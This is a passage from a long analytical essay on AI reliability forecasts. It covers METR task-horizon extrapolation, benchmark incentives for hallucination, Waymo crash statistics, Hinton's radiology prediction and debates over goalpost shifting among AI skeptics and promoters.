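METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, publishes figures that can be used to estimate the delay between models sometimes completing tasks of a given length and completing them reliably. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate on its older set of tasks, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. On a newer set, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent.

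The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons have been growing at about the same pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found doubling times of 207 and 204 days respectively. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At that pace, the gap for Opus 4.5, a factor of 10.7 or 3.4 doublings, amounts to about 14 months. For Mythos Preview it is at least 9 months. The gap therefore looks more like a delay than a fixed limit. If a model now completes a task half the time and the trend continues, its successors will complete it four times in five about a year later.

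*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar result for repeated attempts. If a model has to succeed on all four runs, its 50 percent horizon is on average about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than for one run, equivalent to about five months of progress.

These estimates are rough. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the true gap for Mythos Preview could be larger. METR's original study had too little data to measure a 95 percent horizon with confidence. All of its tasks could be scored automatically, none involved working with other agents, and resource limits were loose, so the horizon on messier jobs could be much shorter. The 80 percent figure also depends on how tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss, whom Zhao cites, found that accounting for these differences changed the 80 percent horizon by a factor of about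 ten.

It is tempting to extend the curve to 99.9 percent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supplied a simple way to do it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50 percent horizon $T_{50}$ as its half-life:

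$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is the continuous version of LeCun's compounding formula, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80 percent horizon should be about 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, it was 25 percent (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Under the same formula, the 99.9 percent horizon is about 1/700 of the 50 percent horizon. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, as in the original study, models would reach 99.9 percent on a task of a given length about six years after reaching 50 percent, and each additional nine would take about two more years.

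METR instead fits a curve with a second adjustable number, $\beta$, which controls how steeply success declines:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

The two curves can be similar in the middle, where there are data, and still differ greatly at the extreme. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives a 99.9 percent horizon of about 25 seconds. METR's curve, with $\beta$ chosen to match the 50 and 80 percent horizons, gives about 0.13 seconds, which is too short to be a meaningful task length. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200. Ord's formula also predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes for this model, but the measured one is 27 minutes.

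Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis of a constant failure rate. Zhao quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao argues that METR's curves can't establish this either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half the tasks of each length had a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half had one of 10 hours, an agent would succeed at 47 percent of one-hour tasks and 44 percent of two-hour tasks. A single constant rate would give about 22 percent for the two-hour tasks. The agent would therefore seem to become more reliable as a task goes on, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

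Running the same task repeatedly can help to distinguish the two explanations. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome in every run, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Zhao uses this kind of agreement to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates are evidence against a constant or falling rate. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao doesn't claim to have settled the matter, since the older result could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths.

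Better curve fitting won't produce a trustworthy figure for 99.9 percent reliability, because METR's original study had only 170 tasks. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 random trials without a failure. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't add new kinds of task. The tests would also have to be nearly free of errors, and they often aren't. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

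People don't reach 99.9 percent on METR's tasks either. On a chart in the original study that Ord discusses, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. But their success rate fell more slowly than a constant failure rate implies. It was still above 20 percent at 12 hours, where the formula predicts about 6 percent. This could mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes, or just that the chart combines people of different ability.

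### False statements

A language model that doesn't know an answer often makes one up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to two ordinary causes. During pretraining, a model that can't distinguish a true statement from a false one of the same kind will inevitably produce some false ones. Afterward, developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which reward guessing.

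The incentive is easy to see. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A guess that is right with probability $q$ then has a positive expected score only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a separate test for false statements would do little as long as the leaderboards reward guessing.

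If the four researchers are right, language models keep making false statements partly because of what developers have chosen to reward, and skeptics who consider the problem inherent in the models are only partly right. Three of the four work at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the problem as fixable, but their point about scoring doesn't depend on who makes it. When models are ranked by the share of questions they get right, one that gets 70 percent right and 30 percent wrong outranks one that gets 60 percent right, gets 10 percent wrong and declines the rest, although it makes three times as many false statements. An error rate therefore means little without the share of questions the model declined.

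The proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every computable language model will hallucinate doesn't contradict this. It assumes that people use the model as a general problem solver, which would have to give the right output for every computable function, and it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that happens to be the correct output. The theorem therefore rules out a model that always gives the right output, but not one that never states a falsehood. In the toy model of rare cases, a system that declined every case it hadn't seen would leave infinitely many cases unanswered without getting any wrong.

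*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the theorem to argue that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations and therefore need outside help, such as document searches and human checks. These may well be useful, but the theorem is a poor argument for document searches, because the same proof applies to a model combined with a fixed collection of documents, which is also a computable system.

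Declining to answer helps only if a model's confidence shows which of its answers are doubtful, and the Princeton measurements suggest that this is improving unevenly. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 had a discrimination score of 0.72, so its confidence gives some information about individual answers, whereas GPT-5.2 scored 0.567, which made its confidence close to useless for this purpose. On GAIA, recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but no better, and sometimes worse, at identifying their own failures. A model that is 70 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but with a penalty of three points for errors, its best policy would be to answer nothing, because its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

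## Driverless cars and radiology

When a language model can't answer a question reliably, declining to answer does little harm. But a driverless car that stops in the road in every uncertain situation is a hazard, and a program that refers every doubtful scan to a doctor saves hardly any work. Driving and radiology are therefore demanding tests of reliability, and unusually well-documented ones, because police, insurers and hospitals count the failures. In both fields, optimists made the boldest dated forecasts, so these cases can also show whether optimists' errors are mainly about reliability.

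### What each side predicted about driving

Skeptics' claims about driving were mostly about rare failures. Marcus made this kind of claim in his argument about outliers. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot who has advised the American road safety regulator, argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that driverless cars' failures are hard to predict and that their software does not understand context as a person would. Neither Marcus nor Cummings gave a crash rate.

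Brooks gave dates instead. When Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, published his table, he explained that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration. He had also written in 2017 about "edge cases", as he recalls in *My Early Experience with Self Driving Cars* (2023). These were his main entries on driverless taxis:

| Service | No earlier than | Situation by summer 2026 |
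|---|---|---|
| Fixed pick-up points, limited hours and weather, one major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Larger areas in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo planned to reach ten by the end of 2026 |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within an area of one major city | 2032 | Waymo has something close to this in San Francisco |
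| Every street in Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport | 2035 | Not due |

The optimists' predictions did worse. Brooks collected 20 that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled. He chose the list and marks it himself, and he doesn't count a car as self-driving if remote staff help it. But some of the predictions failed regardless of his definition. According to a report that Brooks quotes in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that a million Teslas with self-driving hardware would be on the road within a year. In October 2025 Musk said that Tesla's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year. By November he said only that the original fleet of 30 would double, and an employee still sat in the front of each car that carried paying customers.

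Brooks's record is good, but not as good as he presents it. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had dated to 2032. He didn't count it as a miss, because people intervene remotely and the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they will stop. In the summer of 2026, he relaxed his definition and allowed services with remote helpers to count toward the 50-city prediction, which was not at risk under either definition. Under the relaxed definition, the 2032 prediction looks wrong by about eight years, unless the limits on where the cars stop still disqualify Waymo's service.

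Skeptics also celebrated too early. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described skeptics as "ultimately validated". General Motors closed Cruise's taxi business in 2024. But Waymo kept operating and has since driven most of the miles that make a statistical judgment possible.

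### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a probability $F$ of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To show with confidence $C$ that the rate is no higher than $F$, that chance has to fall to $1-C$, which gives

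$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The rule of three, 3 divided by $F$, gives almost the same number. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the result would hold only if there were no deaths.

It takes much longer to show that a car is slightly better than people. Let $H$ be the human death rate and $\lambda$ the car's true rate. For a test with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, Kalra and Paddock use

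$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

If the car has 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, showing this would take about 11 billion miles of driving, or 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving before release.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection matters most if the cars are much safer than people. Over 578 million miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 6.3 deaths on average. They would cause two or fewer only 5 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent for cars that cause 80 percent fewer deaths. A large improvement could therefore be detected after several hundred million miles, while a small one might take decades to confirm.

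### What the crash data show

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of all human drivers in the same cities, excluding freeways, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It gets its own crash data from reports that the federal government requires, and the data on human drivers from police records.

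The approximate counts below are inferred from the company's published rates and reductions. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human figure taken as exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
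| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians instead of 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48 percent, and these make up about half of Waymo's total. The published counts don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes that opened an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, but that difference is too small to mean much.

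A few million miles give only a rough estimate of the injury crash rate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, or about three crashes. The rate is now 0.67. The increase could reflect different cities or just a better estimate.

Waymo's staff also wrote most of the peer-reviewed papers behind the current method, so the analysis is not independent, although anyone can download the data and repeat it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, has complained that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. This objection is weak because the uncertainty depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had and how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's share of national mileage hardly affects it.

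A better objection is that the comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41 percent of fatal crashes. The human injury count also includes a correction for unreported crashes, and Waymo adjusts all the benchmarks for where in each city its cars drive. But the benchmarks would have to be far too high to reverse the result. If the correct benchmarks were only half as high, Waymo would still have about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 64 percent fewer with any injury. In an insurance study led by Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, injury claims over 25 million miles were 92 percent lower than for human drivers overall and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent-model cars.

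There are still too few deaths to judge Waymo's fatality rate, and the company does not report them separately. Its total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their formula requires those miles to be driven without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's roads also differ from the national average, so the benchmark would have to change. Waymo (2026) reported about 220 million miles through March, which suggests a pace of roughly 50 million per quarter. At that pace, it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027, but 11 billion would take another half century.

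### Failures that a crash rate misses

On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that the replies came late, and stopped cars blocked intersections. One unusual event can stop hundreds of cars at once when they all run the same software, whereas a human driver who freezes at a dark light holds up one street.

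The fleet can also repeat a mistake before anyone corrects it. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, and a Waymo misjudged where the pickup was going and hit it. Minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. In December 2025 it issued another recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported further violations after an earlier update meant to fix the problem.

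Waymo has not published how often its cars request help from remote staff. Brooks reports hearsay that it happens every few miles, and he has seen what looked like one case himself. In November 2025 a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in its way each time. It then turned around, probably on instructions from a remote employee. Waymo's remote staff give information or directions but don't steer the car, and the company cites an outside audit that accepts this as autonomous driving. Whether a car had remote help hardly matters for safety statistics, because passengers get the combined system, but it does matter for claims about what the software can do alone and for profits, since each request takes staff time.

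The service also avoids some hard conditions. None of the five cities in the data gets much snow. According to Brooks, Waymo withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. The published comparison excludes freeway miles.

These records refute the important claim that rare situations would cause driverless cars to keep injuring people more often than human drivers do. On city streets in warm places, with remote help available, the cars injure far fewer people. An earlier example defined "safely" as fewer than one serious crash per million miles, and Waymo's rate for serious injuries is about a ninetieth of that limit. The data don't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths or would do as well on freeways and in snow. Nor do they refute the claim that the software will keep failing in unusual situations without human help, which the blackout and school bus incidents support.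 Musk has not yet delivered the private car he promised, one that drives itself anywhere.

Deep learning's share of the credit is less clear. Waymo combines neural networks with laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and conventional programming, so Marcus could count it as another hybrid. But that doesn't justify a prediction that driverless cars in general would remain unsafe.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

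At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years are almost over, and hospitals are still hiring radiologists. American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists that year, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

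His narrower claim about images has held up better than his career advice. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where European programs normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had software read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm alongside the usual two radiologists. The software alone flagged 246 of the cancers, and the two radiologists together flagged 250. However, radiologists still discussed the suspicious scans before deciding whom to call back, so the study did not test screening without radiologists.

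A larger Swedish trial tested a program that sorted scans by risk, sent most of them to one radiologist instead of two, and marked suspicious areas. Kristina Lång and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. The program cut the number of readings by 44 percent, and the radiologists who used it found 29 percent more cancers. Results published in The Lancet in 2026 also covered cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that the higher detection rate came with more missed cancers.

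A doctor using a program's predictions isn't always more accurate than the program alone. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions. The program was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, because the radiologists often gave the predictions too little weight.

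Outside screening, there is stronger support for the claim that deep learning is unreliable on unusual cases. John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could identify which hospital an image came from, and because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, they could use that to help predict the disease. In 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83 percent right and GPT-5 got 30 percent. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but radiologists have to deal with any case that comes in, including diseases that a specialized program wasn't trained to detect.

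A program can be very reliable if it handles only easy cases. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) set one to pick out clearly normal chest X-rays. At a setting that correctly held back more than 99 percent of the abnormal X-rays, it could clear only 28 percent of the normal ones, and a radiologist would still need to read the rest.

Better accuracy would not remove the other obstacles. American rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and someone has to be liable when a program working alone misses a tumor. These problems can be solved. In 2018 the FDA authorized a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, and its maker accepted liability for its errors, though the program only checks for that one disease.

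A program that read scans perfectly would still leave much of a radiologist's work undone. Radiologists in a Vancouver study published in 2013 spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, performed procedures, taught, and talked to other doctors. Cheaper and faster reading may even lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton's forecast failed partly because programs were not reliable enough across the full range of cases, and partly because he treated one task as the whole job. The executives who promised driverless taxis were less wrong on the second point, because driving is most of a taxi driver's work. Driverless taxis were delayed for years mainly by the rare situations that skeptics had warned about, although Waymo then handled enough of these situations to make its cars safer than the average driver.

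## Changing the test after it has been passed

*Goalpost shifting* means changing what counts as success after someone has passed or failed the original test. After his forecast about radiologists failed, Hinton narrowed it to image analysis. Skeptics have made similar adjustments when a model did something they had thought it couldn't do. If skeptics replace every refuted claim about performance limits with a new claim about unreliability, claims about limits will look weak and claims about unreliability strong, even if both are equally easy to refute.

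### Four ways to move the goalposts

A ceiling claim covers a class of systems, a distribution of questions and a pass mark. Skeptics who lose can change any of these, or they can stop discussing average performance:

- They can raise the threshold. After ChatGPT-4o drew the five scenes in Alexander's bet, Marcus asked it for a stage with five odd characters, which is the same kind of task with more to get right.
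- They can replace the task. When Deep Blue won at chess, some people decided that Go was the real test.
- They can narrow the method. "Deep learning can't do this" becomes "deep learning alone can't do this", so a network that uses a calculator no longer counts.
- They can pass from "cannot" to "cannot reliably". One success may refute "cannot", but one mistake is enough to defend a loose "cannot reliably".

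Optimists can change the test in the opposite direction by lowering the pass mark, choosing an easier task, counting more kinds of system, or dropping the word "reliably".

People have complained about such shifts for more than half a century. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said, by the account in *CV*, his online résumé, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Others usually quote him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". He meant that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do doesn't count as intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a related habit, now known as the AI effect, in *Machines Who Think*. Once a program works, people treat it as ordinary computing, which leaves AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

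Chopra (2014), in *artificial intelligence and real understanding*, placed Marcus in this tradition. Marcus wanted a machine that could read a newspaper as well as a person, and Chopra complained that skeptics always find some missing ability to call essential. Eight years later, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a bigger GPT, with nothing else changed, could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters. In The New Yorker in 2014, he had already proposed testing machines with questions about videos, so although the threshold looks raised, at least that part of the demand wasn't a reaction to GPT-3.

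### When a new test is fair

A skeptic sometimes has good reason to reject a result, because a system can pass a test by a shortcut, without the ability the test was meant to measure. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which a model had to choose the unstated assumption behind an argument. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 77 percent, three points below untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct choices. When Niven and Kao added a mirror image of each question, so that these words appeared equally often in correct and incorrect choices, BERT did no better than guessing.

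Other tests, such as chess and the Winograd schemas, turned out not to measure the broader ability they were meant to test. A new test can correct that mistake, but anyone who claimed that passing the old one required that ability was still wrong.

Three questions help separate a fair revision from an excuse. Did the skeptic state the wider claim before the result? Are there reasons for the new test besides the fact that a system passed the old one? Does the skeptic admit that the original prediction was wrong?

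Chollet does well on all three for the second version of ARC. In a 2019 paper, he had stated his wider claim about efficient learning and listed weaknesses in the first puzzles. He had a reason to replace them before o3 existed, because entries to a 2020 contest, mostly using brute-force search, had together solved almost half of the private puzzles. When o3 passed the 85 percent mark, he publicly called the result a breakthrough. The third version's scoring, which counts actions, follows from the same interest in efficiency.

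Counting each version as new evidence for the skeptics is still a problem, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. Models are therefore bound to do badly on each new version at first. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create such tasks any more, which is a clear rule for when to stop. The time models take to catch up is more informative than their first scores, and it fell from about five years for the first version to at most 16 months for the second.

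### Dreyfus and the chess program

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was describing the programs of the time, and part of his evidence was a program by the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus is often said to have predicted that no computer would play good chess, shortly before one beat him, but this simplifies what he wrote.

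In 1967 Dreyfus lost to MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT and an opponent of Dreyfus, had arranged the game. His *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) describes what followed. A newsletter printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's line about amateur chess, and Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

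Dreyfus was right about that sentence, and it may have been accurate. According to *MacHack Attack*, MacHack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, and its provisional rating was 1239, a weak amateur's level. But his paper also contained a forecast. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and wrote in his summary that significant developments in two of them "must await computers of an entirely different sort". A later passage that Papert quotes puts chess in an area that Dreyfus thought digital computers couldn't master, because they can't work through all the possible moves.

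Dreyfus had therefore stated a wider claim beforehand, but it covered chess, so it didn't excuse him. He also denied that he had any loss to admit. His best defense is that he never defined "significant". Papert argued that either reading of the word weakened Dreyfus's case. If MacHack wasn't significant, the supposed limit of digital computers might lie beyond ordinary human play, which made the warning much less interesting. If MacHack was significant, Dreyfus couldn't trust his method of inferring permanent limits from a few years of slow progress.

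Papert also objected that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 depended on an enormous search and showed what such an increase could achieve. Dreyfus's forecast was wrong under any reasonable meaning of "significant", although he wasn't wrong about the programs of 1965.

### Alexander and Marcus in 2022

In June 2022, Alexander's *My Bet* described a cycle. A company shows off a new model, and someone, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. Then a bigger model does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander added that this cycle didn't prove Marcus wrong, because fixing one silly habit of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, wouldn't give it anything like human intelligence.

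In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that newer models were probably more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He and Davis had sorted GPT-3's errors into six groups, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he argued that newer models had solved none of them. He also denied moving the goalposts, because he and Davis had set out their criteria in *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book that went to press before they had heard of GPT-2.

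Marcus does fairly well on the three questions. He had stated the wider claim beforehand, and he admitted that models now got some of his examples right. But he didn't say how rare errors in a group would have to become before he considered the group solved. He allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer absurd mistakes per attempt, and that breaking it might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one. Both concessions are honest, but together they allow for a great deal of progress that wouldn't count against his claim.

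In his next essay, Alexander imagined a benchmark containing every reasoning problem one might ask a person. If GPT-2 got 20 percent right and GPT-3 got 40 percent, he asked, why couldn't some later GPT get 100? He thought the odds that scaling would go that far were close to even, and objected that Marcus treated the question as nearly settled. He suggested that people's models of the world are themselves deep layers of pattern matching, which work badly when someone is very young or dreaming.

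Alexander put the chance of reaching AGI without a further paradigm shift at 40 percent, and the chance of reaching it without deliberately adding the kind of symbolic systems that Marcus favors at 66 percent. His *Open Thread 228* summarizes Marcus's estimates as about 10 and 20 percent. Alexander also corrected his earlier wording, because Marcus had called the failures of language models evidence for his own view, not proof of it. Marcus said he would take both bets, but they depend on what counts as AGI and as a paradigm shift. He pointed out that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic program, both sides could claim victory.

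Marcus's promise about novels and films has a similar problem. It applies only to a system just like GPT-3 but bigger, and the leading companies have since changed their training methods and added other abilities, so he wouldn't have to post the video if a model passed his test today. He stated that condition in advance, so he didn't change the test later, but hardly anyone is likely to build a system that meets it.

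Marcus also cited evidence that others could check. Results from BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors, had just shown that bigger models improved on many tasks but not all, and he called whatever wasn't improving the "wall". Four months later, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues took 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on computer code, beat the average rater on 17 of them when prompted to reason step by step. These limits were much easier to overcome than Marcus had thought, but he was right that something besides size would help.

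In 2022, Alexander and Marcus could have tested their main dispute directly by asking outsiders to write new questions for each of the six groups of errors, giving the questions to adults and to each new model, and comparing the failure rates. Alexander's view implies that the models' rate would fall to roughly the human rate. Marcus would have had to name a rate that the models would stay above. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent takes about 430 questions per model. Marcus and Davis had tried only about 150 examples on GPT-3 and 14 on DALL-E 2, because OpenAI hadn't given them direct access and they relied on favors.

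Both sides expected Marcus and Davis to find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day, so the bet Marcus offered wouldn't have settled the matter, but it could have been a useful measurement. If a day allows 200 prompts and "lots" means 20 failures, Marcus was predicting a failure rate of at least 10 percent on questions designed to be hard. Repeating the search on every later model would have shown how quickly such failures became rarer. But no failure rate could show whether a model has the "genuine causal model of the world" that Marcus considered missing.

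### When tail claims replace ceiling claims

Passing from "cannot" to "cannot reliably" can create the appearance that tail claims last longer. Suppose that skeptics make 100 ceiling claims in one year, and that each has a 20 percent chance of failing in every year it survives. Whenever one fails, its author replaces it with a tail claim that has the same 20 percent chance. After $T$ years, the shares that have failed are

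$$\text{ceiling: } 1-0.8^T \qquad\qquad \text{tail: } 1-\frac{0.2\,T\,(0.8)^{T-1}}{1-0.8^T}$$

After five years, 67 percent of the claims about performance limits have failed, compared with 39 percent of the claims about unreliability. The two kinds are equally easy to refute, and they differ only because the unreliability claims are newer. The gap shrinks as these replacement claims get older, and after ten years the figures are 89 and 70 percent.

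A reader can check for this bias by finding when each tail claim was first made. Marcus says he has stated his views on neural networks publicly since 1992. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that the standard networks of the time couldn't reliably extend a rule beyond their training examples. He also described how such a network might learn that his Aunt Esther had won the lottery and wrongly conclude that similar people had won it too. He later presented this as an early warning about hallucination.

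Similar warnings predate modern neural networks. Dreyfus quotes the machine translation specialist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on why early success had misled his field. Researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and the few that remained were "very hard indeed".

| Tail claim | Early statement | Version with a date |
|---|---|---|
| Networks don't dependably combine parts they know | Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | Marcus, 2025: failures in pictures still easy to find at the end of 2027 |
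| Networks fail on cases unlike their training data | Marcus, 1997 and 2001 | None |
| Networks infer false facts from similar cases | Marcus, 2001 | None |
| Tiny hostile changes fool networks | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 (a finding) | Forecasts of robust accuracy, from 2021 |
| Unusual situations will delay driverless cars | Brooks, 2017 | Brooks, 2018: dates from 2021 to 2035 |
| No AI will reliably write long programs without bugs | Marcus, 2022 | The same prediction: 2029 |

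All but one of these claims are older than GPT-3, so most of them can't be replacements for the ceiling claims that models refuted from 2020 onward. However, most of the early statements are weak tail claims that give no failure rate. Hardly anything could refute them, so it means little that they haven't been refuted. The versions precise enough to fail are newer, and it's too early to credit the ones about pictures and code because they aren't due yet.

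Whether a new test checks the same claim as an old statement is also debatable. In 1997 Marcus's small networks couldn't copy an odd number. In 2025 ChatGPT-4o drew a bear with two heads when Marcus had asked for three. He can fairly say that he identified the cause long ago and that it still produces errors. But the errors now occur on much harder tasks, and his explanation doesn't predict how hard a task has to be before a model fails.

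Old failures can also make current systems look less reliable than they are. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman of New York University warned that researchers often cite failures of outdated models as if they applied to the latest ones. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. Other researchers kept citing this result after newer models had become much more resistant to such distractions. Bowman worried that such habits would leave people unprepared for the harm that more capable systems could do.

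Marcus did something similar in early 2025, when he asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of all the US states. It left some out. OpenAI's o1, a newer model available to subscribers, listed all 50. His test fairly represented what many users got, but it was poor evidence of the technology's limits.

### How promoters move the goalposts

Promoters of AI have long done the same thing. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Dreyfus accused him of suggesting in the meantime that success was close. Simon had announced a program that played "highly creative" endings, but it considered only endings in which one side keeps giving check, which greatly reduces the number of possible moves. Dreyfus said that Simon mentioned this restriction but didn't emphasize it. Papert called the charges completely unfounded and said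 that Simon's papers were models of self-criticism.

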